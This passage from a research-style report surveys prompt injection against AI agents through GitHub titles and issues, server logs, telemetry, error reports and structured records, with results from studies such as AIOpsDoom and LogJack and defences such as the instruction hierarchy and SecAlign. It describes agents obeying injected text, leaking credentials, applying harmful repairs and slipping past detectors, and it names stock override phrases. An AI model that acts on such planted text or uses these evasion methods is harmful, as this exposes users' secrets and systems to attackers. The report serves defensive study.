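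|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | Someone opens a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token, in a comment on the pull request | Paid $100, blocked one command and revised the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | Someone opens an issue or comments on it | Gemini API key, in a public comment | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
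| GitHub Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden comment in the body of an issue | A maintainer assigns the issue to the agent | Four credentials, in a file in a new pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

The Anthropic case is the clearest example of injection through a metadata field. The security reviewer pasted the title into its prompt, and the agent had access to every secret in the runner's environment. It followed the instructions in the title and posted the keys as if they were a finding about the code. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Its new restriction blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs, but Guan objects that another command gives the same result.

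Unlike the other attacks, the one on Copilot required a user to act, because a maintainer had to assign the issue to it. GitHub's normal view of the page hid the injected text, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request. Guan also got past three protections that GitHub had added to Copilot's runtime, which removed secrets from the environment in which commands ran, scanned changes for credentials, and limited network connections. The network limit failed because Copilot has to send code to GitHub to do its job, and the attacker could collect the stolen data there.

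None of this shows that criminals had stolen keys this way. Guan gives no attack success rates either.

### Trusted contributions and missing advisories

Anthropic's documentation warns that its reviewer "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends that a maintainer approve outside contributions before the workflow runs (quoted in Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). GitHub told Guan that the exposure of credentials in Copilot was a known architectural limitation and that it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

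None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number for the flaws. Guan objected to this, telling Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. The companies did not reply to Lyons's questions.

Vendors may have a reason not to issue advisories for prompt injection. An advisory usually names an affected version and a safe one, as GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) does for the Cline release, but with prompt injection there may be no safe version. Telling users to upgrade could give them false confidence, particularly if the upgrade blocks only one command.

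But an advisory can also tell people to change their settings, and Guan has the stronger argument. A warning in the documentation reaches people who are about to install a tool, but it's much less likely to reach the person at risk, who installed it last year. The warning also fits the product poorly, since the pull requests that most need a security review come from people the maintainers don't know.

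### Disclosures from June 2026 onwards

Microsoft reported in June that it had seen injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one, someone opened an issue disguised as a feature request in a copy of a large documentation project. The agent found the right file and proposed a change with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged and published it. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to try out attacks. The attempts were not Microsoft's own tests, but it reports no victims.

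The attempts led Microsoft to examine Claude Code Action. Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside the isolation Anthropic had built around shell commands. In a laboratory test, injected text got the agent to read an API key and reveal it. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on 5 May.

Microsoft's post also recommends the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which maintainers describe a job in ordinary prose. A month later, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published *GitLost*, which describes an attack on a workflow built with it. In the test, the workflow started when an automated process assigned an issue. The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post public comments. The issue's body looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent answered by posting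 the contents of a file from a private repository. The researchers got past GitHub's safeguards against this by varying the wording.

Noma ran the test on its own repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed exploitation by September. The result required a workflow with both broad read access and a way to publish. Also in July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's development platform, could lead coding agents to access sensitive data using a developer's permissions.

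The largest attack through issue text in this period didn't involve a language model. On 1 September someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Owen (2026) explains in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that the posts hid shell commands that would run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a script. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The precaution in Google's workflow is designed to stop this attack, although it doesn't protect against Aikido's. The campaign shows that attackers will post to many projects at once when doing so takes little effort, and a workflow that passes the same text to an agent is just as easy to reach.

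### Commit messages and branch names

Legit's test of GitLab Duo is the clearest demonstration that a commit message can steer an agent, but the evidence is fairly weak. Duo responded to hidden text in a commit message, but Legit used source code, not a commit message, to carry out the theft, and didn't report how often the commit message worked. Other sources mostly mention commit messages in lists. Daelman includes them among the untrusted content that workflows put into prompts and sketches how an attack might work, but the Gemini test used an issue. Isbarov and colleagues note that surveys by practitioners list them too.

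Titles are probably better documented than commit messages because they are easier to use. The event record for a new issue or pull request includes its title, which a workflow can paste straight into a template. A commit message in an outsider's pull request usually reaches the agent only if the workflow or the agent fetches it. That is a small obstacle when the agent reviews code, since the history of a change is useful for review, and Aikido's results with Claude Code Action suggest that fetched text can be as dangerous as pasted text. Maintainers have no good reason to trust a commit message more than a title by the same author.

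There is even less evidence that branch names can be used to steer a model. Bargury found that the account behind the Cline issue had used a branch name to attack a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. The workflow put the name into a shell command, and the shell treated its punctuation as syntax. Git bans spaces in branch names, but the attacker could write a working command without them.

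## Log fields and other telemetry

Visitors' words get into a company's server logs through error messages, and an infrastructure agent may read them later while looking for the cause of an outage. Unlike issue titles and branch names, which projects invite contributors to write, logs are not meant to take text from visitors.

### From a failed request to the agent's context

This invented, harmless entry records a failed login:

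```text
time:      2026-11-03T09:14:22Z
level:     ERROR
service:   login
message:   User "maria.k" is not registered
referrer:  https://shop.example.com/basket
client:    203.0.113.24
```

The application's developers chose the service name, the level and most of the message, but the visitor chose the username. The referrer is normally the address of the page the visitor came from, but the visitor's software fills it in, so it can contain other text. The client field can only hold a network address.

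Attackers can reliably get text into logs by causing errors, because engineers need the details to investigate them. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request for a missing page may leave the requested URL and User-Agent in the log, and a failed login may leave the username.

Log injection is a long-known attack in which someone forges or cuts off log entries by breaking the log's format. Prompt injection through logs leaves the format intact, so strict formatting rules don't stop it. Blocking the request that carries the injected text may not stop it either. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* summarises laboratory tests in which security software correctly blocked a request but kept its text in a log, where an agent later read it and took it for an instruction.

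Telemetry also includes traces and metrics. A trace follows one request through an application's services and may record the requested URL. Metrics are mostly numbers, but an outsider can still change them, for example by sending a burst of requests that fail and raise the error count. A high error count is a common trigger for alerts that start the agent.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist is Google Cloud's assistant for explaining log entries and answering questions about a customer's systems. The security company Tenable tested it by sending a request with injected text in the User-Agent field to a small cloud program of its own. Google's logging service recorded the field in a log entry. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that when the researchers, playing the victim, used the assistant on that entry, its summary included a phishing link they had supplied.

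The interface hid the injected text unless the user opened a section with more details. A general question about the program's latest run could make the assistant fetch the logs and read the text, even if the user hadn't selected the hostile entry.

Tenable also outlines a more serious attack. The assistant could look up a customer's cloud resources, so injected text might have made it search for badly configured ones and put the results in a link. Tenable thinks this should have been possible but doesn't report having done it. It also warns that other sources, such as resource metadata, could carry injected text. Orca tested the metadata route with an Amazon tag.

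Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google announced a fix on 5 March 2025. Log summaries now show a link's address as plain text that the user can't click. Like Docker's and GitLab's changes to image handling, this closes one route to harm, but the model still reads the same log fields.

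### The AIOpsDoom study

Tenable's attack needed a person to click a link. Pasquini and colleagues, of RSAC Labs and George Mason University, studied whether an outsider could get an agent to choose a harmful repair. They posted a preprint in August 2025 and published the full version at USENIX Security in 2026. "AIOps" in the paper's title stands for AI for IT operations.

They assumed an attacker with no account and no knowledge of the agent, and built a tool called AIOpsDoom to play that part. An attack runs as follows:

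1. The tool explores the public website and lists the requests it accepts.
2. It sends faulty versions of those requests with injected text in their fields, so that some of the resulting errors carry the text into the telemetry.
3. The errors set off an alert. In the main tests, this took more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.
4. The alert starts the agent, which reads metrics, logs and traces, including some of the entries with injected text.
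5. The agent reports a cause and a repair, which it or a person can then carry out.

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on three test applications: a social network, an astronomy shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash adds supervision of the agent's workflow and lessons from past failures. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: install software from a source the attacker controlled, return a service to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting.

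The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

The average attack success rate was about 90%. It was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The rate differed little between agent designs, at 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash. Even Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack, chose the attacker's repair in about 82% of trials.

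The applications differed more, as the table shows. Its middle column gives the average number of telemetry entries containing injected text per 100 requests the tool sent.

| Application | Entries with injected text per 100 requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 75 | 97% |
| Astronomy shop | 5.5 | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 22 | 82% |

The attack worked less often on the hotel site than on the shop, even though the hotel site stored about four times as many hostile entries per request. The hotel site's traces were the only telemetry an outsider could influence there, and they recorded only the address of each request. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so software replaces spaces and many punctuation marks with short codes (URL encoding). This badly garbled the injected sentences, and agents often ignored them.

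URL encoding is poor protection, since the attack still succeeded about four times in five on the hotel site. Encoding doesn't explain every failure there either, because in some trials the agent recognised the attack or never received the text.

The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so the agent was less likely to come across a hostile entry. The attack produced only 5.5 hostile entries per 100 requests, but it could succeed if the agent read just one of them.

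The attack can also work without an alert. When Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that inspected the system on a schedule, using Flash with GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why a false diagnosis worked

The researchers then replaced their injected text with ten standard injection phrases, each followed by the harmful repair, and kept everything else the same. Some phrases told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and others asked it to play a character without rules. The researchers tested each phrase three times on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, which had been the easiest setting to attack.

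None of the ten phrases worked. In just over half the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others it ignored the text and reported an unrelated cause.

The text that worked gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and a fix to match. It contained no instruction to abandon the task. The agent's job was to find a cause and a fix, and the log seemed to contain both. The errors were real because the attacker's requests had caused them, so the metrics also showed a problem that needed explaining.

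Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that appears to meet its goal without doing what its designers wanted, and in this case the attacker plants the shortcut.

The comparison somewhat supports Pillar's idea that injected text works better when it fits the agent's task, and unlike Pillar's post, it includes repeated trials. But it doesn't show that fit is the cause. Developers train models to resist well-known injection phrases, so those phrases may have failed because they were familiar.

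Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it to assess invented security logs and gave it no tools. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of malicious entries when the model had no added defences.

Summaries were easier to distort than labels. Without added defences, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases when the model was asked to summarise an entry. The model tended to leave the attack out or play it down, and rarely called it harmless outright. A monitor looking for false "harmless" labels would miss these omissions and understatements.

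Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time at the labelling task, but the real model never followed one. An operator who tests an agent only with well-known attack phrases will therefore probably trust it too much.

In the AIOpsDoom trials, the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one run on the social network, the agent blamed the errors on an outdated web server and gave the server's exact name and version. The agent had looked up both details, which were not in the injected text.

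An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might conclude that the agent had investigated properly. Pasquini and colleagues think such details would help a false repair get past both human and automated review. This is plausible, but they did not test it on reviewers. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have to check whether this version had caused the errors, which takes much longer than checking a version number.

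### LogJack

The AIOpsDoom study covered two models from one company. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven companies in April 2026, using a fixed set of 42 test items, of which 32 contained an injected instruction and ten were harmless controls. The items imitated application logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity, and Shah stored them as real resources in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account.

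Some of the injected instructions were obvious and carried a marker that labeled them as overrides. Others looked like a company's normal repair guidance and cited invented procedure numbers. A third group split the command across lines or hid it in JSON. An agent that obeyed the instructions would have raised an account's permissions, sent data out, changed settings, created resources or, in six items, run an attacker's code.

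The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test program intercepted every command before it could run, so an "execution" in the results means that the model issued the tool call. Shah tried three prompts:

- **Active:** the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- **Passive:** the agent had to report its findings without executing any fixes.
- **Encouraged:** the agent had to use its tools and execute any fix it identified.

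Each model received each item five times under each prompt, giving 160 attack trials per model per prompt. The main measure is the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly copied the injected one. A broader measure counts any dangerous command.

| Model | Exact injected command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Noticed the injection, active | Dangerous command on harmless controls, active | Exact injected command, passive |
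|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

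Llama 3.3 70B copied the injected command in 86.2% of active trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied it in none of its 160. Shah calculates that Sonnet's true rate on these items could still be as high as 2.3%.

Telling agents not to execute fixes greatly reduced how often most models obeyed the injected instructions. GPT-4o's rate fell from 52.5% of trials to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 53.8% to 1.9%. Llama still obeyed in 30% of trials, which was possible because the prompt only asks for restraint and leaves the tools in place. The operator also loses automatic repairs, which may be why they wanted the agent.

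For the encouraged prompt, Shah reports attack results only for the six items that would have run an attacker's code. GPT-4o obeyed in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the active prompt, and Gemini obeyed in all 30, up from 29, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model obeyed these items under any prompt.

The harmless controls contained realistic errors, and some were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, including the steps they took. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of control trials under the active prompt, but no model did so under the passive prompt. Shah points out that an agent that runs whatever commands it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

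Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on the controls (18%) as on the attack items (15.6%), so its overall rate of dangerous commands is no evidence that the injected text influenced it. Its 8.8% rate of copying the injected command exactly is better evidence. Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 control trials but did so in 31 of the 160 attack trials, so the injected text probably affected its behaviour, even though it never copied the command.

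### Noticing an injection and resisting it

Shah argues that noticing an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, because the two Claude models noticed far more injections than the others but each still issued dangerous commands in some trials.

The totals don't quite prove that either model issued a dangerous command in a trial where it noticed the injection. Sonnet noticed the injection in 115 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. These add up to fewer than 160, so the two sets of trials may not overlap. The same is true of Opus.

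A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing. The model called an item suspicious and removed the outside address that the command would have sent data to. But it still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute".

A model can also resist an injection without noticing it, or at least without mentioning it. Kimi K2.5 noticed the injection in about 21% of trials and issued a dangerous command in about 43%, which leaves at least 36% in which it did neither. Whether or not an agent warns about suspicious text, its report doesn't reliably show whether it obeyed the injection, so an operator has to check the tool calls to find out.

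Models detected injected text much less reliably when it looked ordinary. GPT-4o resisted one obvious item in all five trials but copied the command from a disguised item, which cited a procedure number, in all five. Devstral 2 copied a command that attached new permissions and gave as its reason that the logs documented the resolution.

### What the detectors caught

Cloud providers sell detectors that scan text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah passed every tool result through several of them. The detectors recorded what they flagged but blocked nothing, so they could not affect the models' results. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items, an obvious one. Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack item and one harmless control.

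The AWS detector has no score because it doesn't inspect tool results, so Shah's conclusion that log formatting defeated detectors from all three major cloud providers is too broad. For AWS customers, the test revealed a gap in coverage rather than a failure to recognize an injection in text the detector had read.

Shah reports that the detectors flagged the same injected text when it had no log formatting. The proposed explanation is that timestamps, service names and error messages make an instruction look like routine operational text to a classifier trained on more obvious attacks.

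Pasquini and colleagues found similar results for AIOpsDoom when they ran three detectors on every line the agent received. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors missed all the injected text, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15% of it. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have thought they worked perfectly.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that such bypasses fall outside its reward programme however serious they are.

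### Limits of the two studies

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in both studies, and the results suggest that newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o in the AIOpsDoom trials, and the two Claude 4.6 models had the lowest rates of exact copying in LogJack. No one appears to have published a rerun of either study on later models. The percentages apply to the models as they were when tested, so they are not a reliable guide to the risk of an agent running on a different model.

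The researchers also wrote their own tests. Shah composed the LogJack items and judged their difficulty. Pasquini and colleagues generated their text automatically but chose the three repairs and the form of the false diagnosis. Neither study let the attacker learn from failures, so the results probably understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. On the other hand, the main AIOpsDoom trials assumed a defender who had never considered the attack.

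The AIOpsDoom test applications had no real fault. The agent received an alert about errors the attacker had caused, and the injected explanation had no true one to compete with. During a real outage, the telemetry would also contain evidence of the actual cause, so the agent might be less likely to accept the false diagnosis.

The weakest part of LogJack's measurement is the list of text patterns that decides which commands count as dangerous, a method Shah calls brittle. This brittleness affects the broader measure most, because an exact copy of an injected command is easy to recognise.

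Both studies gave agents permissive tools, including shell access. Commercial agents may have less power. For example, AWS advises customers to grant only read-only permissions to its DevOps Agent, which investigates outages. The agent still reads untrusted values, and AWS discusses prompt injection in its security documentation, listing logs and resource tags among the data the agent takes in.

Read-only permissions would prevent most of the harm in LogJack, where the danger comes from commands the agent issues itself. They would do less against AIOpsDoom, where an attack counted as successful once the agent recommended the harmful repair. A read-only agent can still recommend a repair to an engineer who has permission to make it.

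### A fake health alert in a Kubernetes cluster

Shah's test program stopped every command before it ran. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Straiker in which nothing stopped the agent. The target was a fictional coffee shop with a website on Kubernetes. An agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service monitored the site and could change the cluster without human approval.

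The researchers tried to log in with a fake telemetry record in the username field. The login failed, and the agent found the record when it reviewed recent failures. The record followed the naming conventions of OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard, and described a believable fault in a monitoring component. It also included a repair written as a manifest, a file that specifies what Kubernetes should run.

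The agent applied the manifest, which started a container with far more access to the underlying machine than monitoring requires. The researchers used that access to take control of the machine, encrypt the shop's files and replace its website with a ransom demand. The agent then tried to restore the site, but the researchers' software kept undoing its repairs for 20 minutes.

The manifest's labels and annotations presented the new container as part of the shop's existing monitoring, which made a harmful change look routine. Unlike the Docker label in DockerDash, they contained no instructions. The injected text entered through the username. The labels and annotations could mislead an engineer as well as an agent. Whoever writes a manifest chooses its labels, so a label that names a monitoring tool is not evidence that the container is connected to that tool.

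Arrucha cites this metadata as one reason the attack looked legitimate. That may be right, but Straiker reports no run without the metadata, so it is unclear whether the agent would have applied a manifest with no labels or annotations.

Straiker also built the cluster and the agent. According to Arrucha, the attack produced exactly the situation described in the agent's prompt, a failed login next to a health record showing a fault, and the agent applied the remedy as instructed. This makes its compliance much less surprising. The post doesn't name the model or give an attack success rate. It is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could manipulate a typical agent, though it is good evidence of how much damage an agent with these permissions could do.

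### Error trackers and dashboards

In these cases, the attacker relied on an application to copy a value into its logs, but some telemetry services let outsiders submit the whole record. Sentry, a widely used error tracker, collects reports from visitors' browsers, so websites that use it include a public key for sending them. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

Tenet Security used this to attack coding agents and called the method agentjacking. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers put formatted text in an error report's message field and in the names of some other fields. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP. The injected text looked like Sentry's own advice, and the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

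Prompt injection through field names is unusual. Most precautions concern values, but if a typed schema restricted every value and let the sender invent new field names, the sender could still put an instruction in a name.

Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests against more than 100 organisations, and found 2,388 organisations with keys an attacker could use. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as the agents Tenet hijacked. Neither article gives the number of trials or separate rates for each agent, so the 85% rate is hard to compare with LogJack's figures.

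According to The Next Web, the agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. In LogJack, by contrast, one added instruction stopped most models. That instruction was not to execute fixes, which an agent can follow without knowing who wrote the log. To ignore untrusted data, an agent first has to work out which data is untrusted, and the false report looked like guidance from Sentry.

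Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter for one specific piece of text, which won't stop a reworded attack. Sentry's wider point is reasonable, though, because a service that accepts errors from any visitor's browser can't reliably recognise a false one.

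Researchers and vendors also disagree about how much user action such attacks need. In April 2026 Noma reported a flaw in Grafana, a popular tool for displaying telemetry on dashboards. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* explains that injected text could make Grafana's assistant leak private data through a displayed picture, the same route as in Ask Gordon and GitLab Duo. Grafana had a check to block pictures from outside servers, but Noma found a way around it.

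Noma described the theft as automatic and invisible to the user. Grafana fixed the check but disputed that description. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told Hackread that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned that they were malicious. Grafana found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

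## Whether a structured format makes a model treat text as data

Docker labels and Sentry error reports both delivered text written by strangers to agents in correctly formatted records. Software could identify exactly where that text began and ended, yet the agents still acted on it.

### From a JSON record to the model's input

Suppose a developer describes an image with a harmless sentence that contains quotation marks. JSON uses the same marks to show where a value ends, so the program that writes the record escapes the ones inside the sentence by putting a backslash before each.

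```json
{
  "status": "running",
  "description": "Produces \"draft\" invoices. Ask billing before deleting them."
}
```

The sentence then travels to the model in five steps:

1. A parser reads the record. The backslashes tell it that the inner quotation marks belong to the value, so it recovers the original sentence.
2. A validator compares the record with its typed schema. The status has to be an allowed word, but the description only has to be a string, perhaps below some length, so it passes.
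3. The agent's program writes the record out as text again and adds it to the context.
4. A tokenizer splits the context into tokens and replaces each with a number. The words about billing get much the same numbers as they would in a user's request.
5. The model predicts its next token from all of these numbers together.

Escaping guarantees that the developer's sentence cannot end its field early, add a second field or change the status when the data is parsed, no matter what the developer writes. Without escaping, a stranger could forge a status and mislead ordinary software as well as the model.

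But the guarantee only covers where the value ends. No parser runs in step 5, and the model may or may not take the punctuation as a sign that the sentence is only data.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Developers of chat models have tried to add the missing separation through training. They divide the context into messages and give each a role. The system message holds the operator's standing instructions, the user message holds the request, and tool messages hold results such as the record above. Reserved tokens mark where each message starts. Well-written software never converts ordinary text into these tokens, so a label can contain text that looks like a reserved token but not a real one.

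The model still has to learn what the roles mean. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which a model ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI's published rules for its models now give tool messages "no authority", as Gros and Gleave (2026) note in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a dataset for training frontier models to follow the hierarchy.

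Ranking instructions can only help when two of them conflict. The false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom study did not contradict anything the operator had asked for. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool results could still have accepted these diagnoses, because its job includes relying on logs.

Models also follow the ranking unreliably. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, some with reasoning both on and off, on 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario contained harmless instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as several ways to capitalise the same field name. The researchers kept the wording of the instructions fixed and changed only their position, their role and the label naming their source. They scored almost 1.9 million replies.

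In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file to write, it followed the operator's policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in its proper role than when the same words came first in a user message, with a label naming the operator. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When a tool result conflicted with the user, Qwen3-14B with reasoning off followed the user in only 53% of the replies that followed either one. The models almost never mentioned that their instructions conflicted, so an operator would rarely learn of it from their replies.

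These were ordinary conflicts, not attacks, and the models came from only three families. One family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was a partial exception. Its developers had trained it on a hierarchy, and in tasks that involved acting it usually followed the operator's instruction over later ones. Training therefore seems to help, but the role marker alone has little effect.

### StruQ, SecAlign and their successors

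StruQ (short for "structured queries"), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published as a preprint in 2024, was inspired by the fix for SQL injection. A program puts the operator's instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the input, marks them with reserved tokens, and deletes any imitation markers from the data. The researchers train the model on examples with a stray instruction in the data part, where the correct response is to ignore it.

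SecAlign, which followed later that year, trains the model on examples that each have two answers, one that does the real task and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, so the model learns to avoid the second as well as to produce the first.

StruQ and SecAlign both use software to separate instructions from data, but the model only learns to respect that separation. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data, but it doesn't guarantee this in the way that a database guarantees it will never run a parameterised value as a command. An attacker can therefore search for injected instructions that the model still follows. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) did this with access to the models' internals and weakened both defences, StruQ more than SecAlign.

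*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) extended the method to newer models and to agents. One of its tests was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while some tool results contain injections. For Qwen3.6-27B, training cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. However, the attacks were static, meaning they were not adjusted to the defence.

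*SecPO* (2026) instead trains a model against injections that adapt to it during training. The paper reports substantially better security than Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack, with similar utility. The improvement also means that Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rates against static injections overstated its protection against a persistent attacker.

Attack rates can also be low because an agent can't reliably call tools, whether for its user or for an attacker. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and the untrained model in its own AgentDojo setup. No attack succeeded against either version, but each completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one recorded failure, the untrained model wrote a plan in prose where the software needed a JSON tool call.

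### The same text in different formats

To test whether format itself matters, researchers would give the same model the same injected words at the same point in the same task, and change only the format. Most new defences don't allow that comparison. For example, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models to read marked data blocks without executing them, then compares them with ordinary models that receive the text in standard chat formatting, so both the training and the format differ.

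Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a clean test with *ToolHazard*, a set of simulated systems for attacking agents. They returned tool results as free-form text, JSON or YAML and kept all other settings the same. Attacks succeeded substantially more often in free-form text. They suggest that explicit syntax partly isolates the injected text, but they didn't test this explanation.

The attack success rate against GPT-5 also varied with the style of injection, from about 1% to 59% across the six styles in the main experiment, so a format that helps against one style may not help against another. Injections worked better in the later fields of a tool result. Laddha and colleagues found nearly the reverse when one message contained two conflicting instructions, as models usually followed the first. The difference might be because an injection in a record mostly competes with data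 rather than with another instruction, but an operator would be unwise to rely on reordering fields.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports results on format that are consistent with ToolHazard's. It gave 13 models web pages containing injections, in 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, 1.1% when they received HTML, and 0.2% when they received the raw response from the server. Some of this gap is spurious, because HTML and raw responses are much longer and some models ran out of room before they could produce an answer.

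The location of an injection also affects how often it succeeds. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that write compliance documents, found that injections succeeded 73.2% of the time when appended to the prompt and 57.0% of the time when placed inside the source document.

Tool results matter most for an infrastructure agent because nearly every record arrives in one. Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, expected tool results to be the safest place for untrusted text because they rank lowest in the hierarchy. The researchers had seven models grade other models' answers, placing each answer in either a user message or a simulated tool result. An automated attacker had seven rounds to improve its text against each placement. The researchers then tried the best text from each search on 60 new items.

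The table gives the average attack success rates for grading maths answers. The warning told the judge not to trust the answer. In all four layouts, the judge's instructions were in the system message.

| Model | User message | Tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
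| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Without a warning, every model was more vulnerable to attacks in a tool result than in a user message, although the gap for GPT-5.4 could be chance. With a warning, almost every attack on GPT-5.4 failed in a user message, but most succeeded in a tool result. The effect was weaker on the other two grading tasks. Across all three tasks, the tool result was clearly worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in one.

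Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn in training to treat tools as a source of truth, so a false claim that someone has already checked an answer is more convincing when a tool appears to report it. Infrastructure agents may share this weakness, since they get nearly all their information from tools. But the study tested models that only judged answers, and didn't test whether an agent would make a harmful tool call.

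No one appears to have published a test that sends identical metadata to an infrastructure agent as prose, JSON, YAML and a tool result. Isbarov and colleagues' paired comparison on GitHub is closer to infrastructure work, but it varies the delivery route, not the format. The available evidence suggests that JSON or YAML is somewhat safer than flat text, and that putting text in a tool result is not reliably safer than putting it in a user message. It is therefore reasonable for operators to keep records structured, but they shouldn't count it as a defence.

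### A public competition against 13 models

Researchers' own test injections may be weaker than what a determined person would write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to write such injections, with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with British and US government AI institutes and several AI companies.

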